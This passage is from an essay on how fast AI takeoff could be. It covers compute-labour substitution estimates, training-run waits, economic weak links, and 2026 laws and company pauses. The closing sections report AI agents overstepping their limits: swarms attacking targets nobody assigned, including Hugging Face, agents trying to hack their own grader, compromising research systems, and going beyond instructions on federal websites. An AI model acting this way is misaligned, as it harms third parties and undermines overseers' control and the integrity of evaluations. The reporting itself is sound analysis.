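Economists describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to AI research, it is

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. Each is a multiple of its starting level, so *K* = *L* = 1 gives *Y* = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of computing power at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is

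$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If ρ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the computing term. With *K* fixed at 1, the pace can never exceed $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. For equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, that limit is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 50 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 | 32 | None |
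| −0.1 | 0.91 | 5.8 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The elasticity also describes how a laboratory responds to prices. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that minimises its costs will give each researcher twice as much computing when σ is 1, 78% more when σ is 0.83, 64% more when σ is 0.71 and 41% more when σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes relatively more expensive takes a larger share of the budget, because the laboratory can't switch away from it enough to offset the higher price.

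Equal weights are a convenient guess, and changing them moves the ceilings a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was around a third of the cost of developing models. Giving computing the remaining two-thirds of the weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at −0.4.

Even a low ceiling doesn't make takeoff slow by itself, because at 5.7 times the old pace, ten years of progress fit into less than two. Takeoff is slow when there is a ceiling and ideas also get harder to find. Suppose algorithmic efficiency was doubling every four months when AI took over the research, each doubling cuts the pace by 29%, and AI labour is unlimited from the first day. With a ceiling of 5.7 times the old pace, progress falls back to one doubling every four months after five doublings, which take about nine and a half months. With a ceiling of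 32 times, it falls back to that pace after ten doublings, which take 11 months, and the next ten doublings would take about 30 years.

In this calculation, unlimited superhuman labour produces 20 to 40 months of progress at the old pace in a year or less, followed by a long slowdown. Whether that counts as a slow takeoff depends on how far beyond human level AI gets during the burst. It also depends on an assumption that many people reject, that experiments need as much computing power after a thousandfold gain in efficiency as they did before.

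### Two answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They first worked out what would follow from each value if chips were fixed and AI could replace human researchers:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only the condition from research returns, *r* > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With a weight of one third, *r* would have to be above 3, which is higher than most estimates.
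- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

They then collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. They judged how easily computing and staff can replace each other by how companies responded to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages and companies shift heavily towards it, the two must be good substitutes.

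That comparison gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If researchers must test ideas at nearly full scale, a chip that could run ten useful experiments in 2018 might run only a small part of one in 2024. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

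The same facts can produce both results, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computing falls to a quarter, the largest models need 16 times as much computing, and the laboratory gives each researcher 16 times as much. If we measure raw computing, its price relative to wages fell fourfold and its use per researcher rose 16-fold, so σ is 2. If we instead count near-frontier experiments, the price of each rose fourfold, because it takes 16 times the computing at a quarter of the price. The number of experiments per researcher didn't change, so σ is 0.

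Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The staff counts mix researchers with everyone else, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. Much of what the company counted as training may have been experimental.

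The contrast held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Restricting the sample to DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. Taken at face value with equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300, which might not matter for years. The estimate is also too close to 1 for the data to show whether there is a ceiling.

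### Epoch's factories and Davidson's replies

Before there were any estimates for AI companies, researchers at Epoch AI used one from a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. Epoch argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also said that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself.

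An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which with equal weights caps progress at about six times the old pace. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson wrote that other economic estimates of ρ he had heard of ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times the old pace. He doubted that any of these estimates applied to an automated laboratory. Studies of factories typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas such a laboratory might have thousands of times as much labour for each chip, far outside the range in which the formula has been tested.

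Substitution may also become easier over time. A factory that doubles its workforce this month will leave some workers idle, but over the years it can redesign production to use them. Davidson notes that long-run estimates tend to support this, and he thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. This is speculative, since reorganising research also takes experiments to find out what works.

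Davidson's point about quality is more persuasive. Factory studies count workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. A better researcher needs fewer experiments to learn the same thing. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but it is hard to dispute that better researchers would speed up progress, and a CES formula that uses a simple head count can't represent that effect.

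He also thinks the low ceilings are implausible in themselves. With unlimited superhuman labour, a laboratory could optimise all its software, catch subtle bugs before they ruined a run, and work on improvements such as better scaffolds that need few large experiments. He finds it hard to believe that this would speed up progress less than tenfold. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were less sure. They guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. If those guesses are close to the ceiling, equal weights would put σ between 0.5 and about 0.8, much the same as in manufacturing.

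Davidson's best guess was a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He concluded that computing power probably wouldn't block the early stages of an explosion but might well do so later. Even early on, the value of ρ matters. With 1,000 times as much labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could achieve, within a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute. That is high for such an extreme event, but he still expected something, quite possibly a shortage of computing power, to prevent it.

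### Do experiments get cheaper?

Davidson's most important reply is that laboratories are short of experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. The two inputs, *K* and *L*, then grow at the same rate, so the value of ρ hardly matters and the outcome depends on *r* again.

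One objection is that researchers want to experiment on better models as well as cheaper ones. If the largest training run always uses a tenth of the chips, a laboratory has enough chips for ten runs of that size, however good its algorithms are. An algorithm that doubles the value of each experiment also doubles the effective size of the model the experiment is supposed to inform. Whitfill and Wu include this effect in their second version, which is why better algorithms don't relieve the bottleneck there.

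A laboratory could get around a shortage of computing power for a while by not making its models bigger. It could hold their ability constant and use every gain in efficiency to reduce the computing power they need, so that it could run more experiments and more AI researchers each month. It would use the improved methods to train a much more capable model only later. The number of AI researchers would therefore explode before their intelligence did. This strategy works only if methods developed on small models still help on the large one, which Epoch AI identifies as a crux of the debate.

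In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing it took to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed on eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or with no more total computing than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on computing would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

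This is good evidence that people can discover useful ideas with little computing power. It is weaker evidence that a laboratory could do without large experiments, because the list contains only ideas that later worked in large models, and someone needed a great many chips to find out which ones did. Half of the ideas may also have supplied much less than half of the improvement. Among the innovations that did use significant resources, the amount required doubled every year.

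Some algorithmic improvements help little until models are large. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly 100-fold and less than eightfold. In an extreme case, new algorithms would eventually bring no further benefit without more computing power, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would stop. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building ever larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

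### Why hasn't labour become the bottleneck?

The CES formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so it can be checked against history. If extra labour is nearly useless without more computing, extra computing should be nearly useless without more labour. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, computing power for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and the inputs had been evenly balanced in 2012, labour would now limit progress so severely that a sensible laboratory would spend only about 2% of its research budget on chips. Laboratories actually spend most of their research budgets on chips and want more of them.

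Davidson accepts this as an argument against the plain model with a low ρ. He thinks it has less force if the input is near-frontier experiments, because the number of those hasn't exploded. That number has probably fallen. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train a notable model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of full-sized training runs the world's chips could support shrinks by roughly a fifth to a third every year.

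That keeps the formula viable but raises a new problem. If near-frontier experiments were essential and getting scarcer, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. A defender of the formula can answer that the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and made up the difference. But anyone who gives that answer accepts that labour can replace experiments to some extent, at least over the range that laboratories have been through so far.

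A thought experiment by Chan and colleagues also suggests that adding researchers would speed up progress, since progress would surely slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or a tenth as fast. But the gain could be much smaller than the loss. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold cut in labour reduces the pace to about a quarter, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only about 2.4. The thought experiment doesn't show how close a present-day laboratory is to its ceiling.

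### Taking chips away

The direct way to settle this is to change the inputs on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing, then compare their results. Since this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of some of the people. A survey would be cheaper still. It would ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

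However, small changes would reveal almost nothing about a ceiling. Under the formula with equal weights, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if it is −0.4. No survey of managers could detect that difference, yet there is no ceiling if ρ is 0, while at −0.4 progress can never be six times faster. Taking away most of a team's computing would reveal more. A team left with 1% of its chips would keep 10% of its pace if ρ were 0, about 6% at −0.2, 4% at −0.4 and 2% at −1. A laboratory could run this test for a few months with several small teams, and the teams with fewer chips would cost less to run than the others.

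Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because a team with few chips can borrow discoveries from teams with many, and a few months is too short to learn a new way of working. At the end, the laboratory would also have to test the ideas from the teams with few chips on a large model, to see whether they help only small models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments among the data they wanted, and no laboratory has published a result.

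Forecasters have to assume how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental computing as the only input, partly because that is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics. In such a model, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress.

### What the laboratories reveal

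People inside the companies don't claim to know the answer either. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, call the evidence on computing mixed. They write that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they must. Some of them work for companies that have figures on how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI, and the group asks governments to consider requiring reports on that split.

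At OpenAI, the number of tokens per researcher grew far faster than the number of experiments. A queue for chips would produce roughly this pattern, though so would a lot of low-value agent activity. But OpenAI also gave coding agents a much larger share of its research computing. Those chips could have run experiments, so the company apparently valued the agents' extra thinking more than whatever it gave up.

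METR found that Anthropic, which keeps buying chips, faced no significant shortage of experimental computing within the next 12 months. This is the closest thing to an outside check. The ceiling in the CES formula is proportional to *K*, so if research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 19 after one year and 62 after two. A shortage of computing power could hold takeoff back for many years only if the supply of chips grew much more slowly than that.

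## How much must wait for training runs, factories and the outside world?

A laboratory with all the chips it wanted would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. An AI system can help with the next round of research only after someone has built, trained and tested it. These waits rule out the most extreme takeoffs, but they would stretch takeoff over many years only if each round took a long time and brought a modest gain. The wider economy faces longer waits than laboratories do, so daily life could change slowly even while AI improves very quickly.

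### Why progress can't run to infinity

Some economic models of self-improvement predict that AI capability will become infinite on a particular date, shown on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but the curve might fit part of a real intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University points out that these models treat improvement as continuous, whereas real improvements come in steps.

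Let $T_n$ be the generation time of the *n*th step, meaning how long that turn of the loop takes, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the capability it adds. Ord proves that the curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The first condition means that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. The second means that their gains add up to more than any fixed amount. If the waits shrink too slowly, the first condition fails, however large the gains are.

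Suppose the first turn takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before (6 months, then 3, then 1.5). Infinitely many turns would fit into two years. Even if every turn added the same small amount of capability, capability would pass any given level before the two years were up. But the twentieth turn would have to last about a minute, and in that minute AI would have to design, train and test its successor.

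Now suppose no turn can take less than three months. The turns then last 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so only four fit into the same 24 months, and each later year allows four more. A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote. Even turns that shrink toward zero can fail to produce one. Turns of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit as the pattern continues.

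Ord's result limits how explosive a takeoff can be, but a takeoff within that limit could still be fast. If a system has capability *A* and each turn adds *A*², a system that starts at 2 reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month turns, that takes one year. This growth is far faster than exponential, though it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up, without any explosion, could be dangerous.

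He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would at first be faster than exponential, because generation times would fall as AI took over work that people do slowly. Once generation times reached a minimum, growth would be exponential and very fast if each generation still improved AI by the same percentage, and it would later level off. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear instead.

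Burtsev models the loop like an epidemic and gives a formula for how much a fixed wait limits growth. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each turn of the loop takes six months, the effects of an improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however much other research effort the laboratory adds. Three-month turns would raise that limit to about fivefold a year. A fixed wait therefore holds progress back much more when the feedback is only just strong enough to sustain itself.

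### How long the loops take today

According to Ord, the loops that could contribute to self-improvement take anywhere from seconds to decades. The rough lengths below also draw on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| What changes | Rough length of one turn |
|---|---|
| The program around the model | Seconds to hours |
| An existing model, through further training | Much less than three months |
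| A newly pretrained frontier model | About three months for the training run, plus research and testing |
| A chip design, made in existing factories | Weeks to begin production; about a year to make as many chips as already exist |
| Chip factories and large power plants | Years |
| The basic technology for making chips | Up to decades |

The first two loops could each complete a cycle in days. Weco's system proposed a new version of its research agent about every two hours, and a laboratory could plausibly fix a particular weakness with a few days of further training. But Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same, and Weco's loop seemed to do so.

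Pretraining is therefore the most important wait for a software intelligence explosion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Chan and colleagues say training runs can still take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much such waits would slow an explosion.

Training runs have actually been getting longer. Epoch AI found that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and in 2025 it expected this to stop around 2027, at roughly nine months. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start now, or start later with better chips and algorithms but less time. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the best length for the run is

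$$L = \frac{1}{g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips' performance per dollar rises 1.35-fold. Together these make *g* about 1.4 per year, so the best length for a training run, *L*, is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, *L* would fall to about one month. A software explosion would give developers a reason to shorten their training runs, because a long run would end with an outdated model.

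Laboratories could shorten training runs by using efficiency gains to save time. When a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, a laboratory can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Cutting a 100-day run to five days would take a 20-fold gain. That would take more than three years at the 2.5-fold yearly pace that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, or about four months if progress were ten times faster. The laboratory would have to give up the extra capability those gains could have produced, and the training would have to work when compressed into five days.

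Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress. Under its middle assumptions, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles if retraining is ignored. Retraining requires a sixth doubling, which the laboratory uses to halve the length of its training runs, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

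The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In one of Forethought's simulations, an explosion that takes five months without retraining takes 10 months if the first run lasts 30 days and 16 months if it lasts 100. Across all its cases with 100-day runs, the explosion takes between 4.6 and 27 months. The simulations retrain the model continuously and end at infinity, which Ord's theorem rules out for any loop with a minimum wait. But a takeoff can finish long before reaching infinity, and even 27 months is far less than the many years a slow takeoff requires.

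Running several training runs at once helps less than it might seem. A laboratory that starts a run every month gets a new model every month, but an idea from one of those models still has to wait for a complete run before it can produce a better researcher. But researchers can keep working while the next model trains, and they can use every improvement to the software around the model immediately.

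Suppose every generation of AI models needed nine months of training and three months of testing, with no way to shorten either. If each generation brought only as much progress as a typical year does now, takeoff would proceed at today's pace, however many AI researchers were at work. If each brought five years' worth of progress, two generations would bring a decade's worth in two years.

### If software is not enough

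A takeoff that depends on better or more chips would have to wait longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. The loops they consider most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest. If the software loop did not keep accelerating, AI could still set off an intelligence explosion by using robots to build factories that make chips for more AI, but each cycle might take years at first.

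The world's stock of AI chips has kept growing quickly even though factories take years to build, because factories that companies began earlier keep opening and existing ones can make more AI chips. But long construction times prevent companies from quickly building new factories to meet a sudden rise in demand. If a laboratory automated its research in 2028 and demand for chips rose tenfold, a factory begun then that took three years to build wouldn't help until 2031, and by then a software explosion would have either run its course or petered out.

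Of the delays that could keep takeoff slow, waiting for new hardware is the most convincing, provided that AI can't speed up construction much. Robots and better planning might shorten construction, although robotics has advanced more slowly than most of AI.

### What the remaining human tasks hold back

A builder who gets free, instant architectural drawings still has to wait for the bricklayers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), applies this idea to AI and economic growth. It treats the economy as a long list of essential tasks, in which an abundance of one can't easily make up for a scarcity of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links".

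Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means one task can't easily substitute for another. The table shows how much the result depends on that value.

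| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, about a third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ at 0.3, infinitely good AI for every job that can be done at a computer would raise output by less than a fifth. But the calculation leaves out displaced workers moving into the remaining jobs, which would raise output further, and anything the AI could invent, such as a robot that can lay bricks.

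In the full model, automation produces ideas, and ideas make more automation possible. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, yearly growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

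These figures come from a draft that Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. The figures rest on a measurement they call heroic, in which they asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

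A larger question is whether past automation is a good guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mostly because he expects automation sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that disagreement about weak links largely explains why economists expect so much less growth from AI than the people who build it.

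### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow economic change, but they start from how organisations adopt inventions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and spreading those products through society. They expect the later stages to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

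AI could shorten only some of the delays in testing new drugs. It may propose a promising drug in days, but a trial still has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. The main trial of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that predates modern AI, recruited patients for two years from 2019 and followed each for 18 months, so the results arrived in September 2022. AI could speed up recruitment. Lecanemab slowed decline by only about a quarter, an effect that takes many patients and a long time to detect, so a much better drug would also show its benefit sooner. But AI couldn't shorten the wait for some side effects, which take years to appear.

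Sometimes people can avoid a bottleneck. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies that got around Western research costs by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. This still took years of trials, dealings with regulators and changes to institutions. AI might find similar workarounds in much of the economy, but somebody would still have to build them and get permission to use them.

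Most of these delays have little direct effect on AI research, because AI companies build the tools they use. The indirect effect is financial. Technologik argues that laboratories must eventually justify their spending with real-world use, and quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company buying $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue grew a year later than expected. Slow adoption could therefore slow chip purchases, and so slow a takeoff that depended on more chips. It would have much less effect on a takeoff driven by better algorithms alone.

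### Can automation outrun the drag?

The strength of the weak links depends on how long they remain. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where machines eventually take over nearly every task, once the split of income between workers and owners has settled, yearly growth in income per person is roughly

$$\text{growth} \approx 0.5\% + 1.43\,x$$

Here *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 0.5% is how fast people improve at the rest. If *x* is 1.7%, the starting rate in the ordinary-business version, growth is about 3%. If *x* is 20%, growth is about 29%, close to Bayesian Investor's forecast. Weak links are just as essential in both cases, but they disappear much faster in the second. The formula allows 29% growth, but an economy may not easily reach it because investment would also have to keep up.

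In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has had unusually high returns. To get the 13% figure, they assume that tasks substitute for one another easily enough to rule out weak links. They accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that if automation is only just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic.

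An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), found bottleneck arguments fairly weak because even incomplete automation could bring enormous temporary gains. It put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given near-complete automation. That estimate leaves a substantial chance that Jones and Tonetti are right about the next few decades. The dispute is about whether AI takes over human tasks at the pace of earlier machines or much faster. Earlier machines would be a poor guide to the pace of AI that could do nearly any cognitive task.

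A slow economy would not necessarily give people time to prepare for dangerous AI. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one. Someone whose AI was superhuman only at software could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while growth figures still looked ordinary.

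## Could law or voluntary restraint keep takeoff slow?

Governments and AI companies could choose to slow AI development even if no technical obstacle slowed it. Licences for large training runs, caps on computing power or limits on automated research would slow it directly. Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and letting auditors in would keep outsiders informed but let developers set the pace. By December 2026, the main AI laws mostly required developers to disclose information. Companies had also paused some training, often for only a few weeks. Forecasters estimated that a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous AI by two or three days.

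### What four laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They must report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models, and regularly send the state a summary of the internal risks. The law therefore covers even models that the public never uses, but it does not limit how capable a model may be or how soon a company may build the next one.

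SB 53 could slow a developer indirectly, since the state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework promised a pause in some situation, the company would have a legal reason to pause. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. This would let Anthropic leave its more demanding promises out of the enforceable document.

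New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely, including on internal use. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the only part that could have held a model back, but the governor and legislators dropped it.

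Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Auditors could examine a developer's internal use of AI wherever its safety plan covers that use, and might find that the developer had broken the plan. But the law does not set a pace for development.

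The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over released models than over models used only inside a company. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. These duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers would have few duties to regulators for that model.

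That gap matters more for takeoff than for most other risks because the feedback loop runs on models inside the laboratory. An unreleased model can help design its successor as well as a released one can. Blocking a release would reduce the developer's revenue, which might slow later chip purchases, but the research could continue.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading companies accepted in the autumn, encourages common standards and outside evaluators, but it is voluntary.

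### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that commitment in February. In June it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since the summer. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

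Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic committed to this at once, on its own. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), this would need an exemption from American antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. The third was to negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared such a limit to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it barely possible.

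Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company moved more than 100 people from capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. An AP report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied by January.

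OpenAI stopped more of its work, though mostly in response to incidents. On 20 July it shut down a service used in training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

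Restricting one model may do little to slow a laboratory as a whole, because the computing power can move to other models. When tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills, the company restricted it, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the fall. If Astra-class models had been using a quarter of the chips, for example, total use would have fallen by only 2%.

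OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

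OpenAI's closer monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, and the company acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases. A company that holds back for long can also lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. As Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

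### Why a six-week delay costs the loop only days

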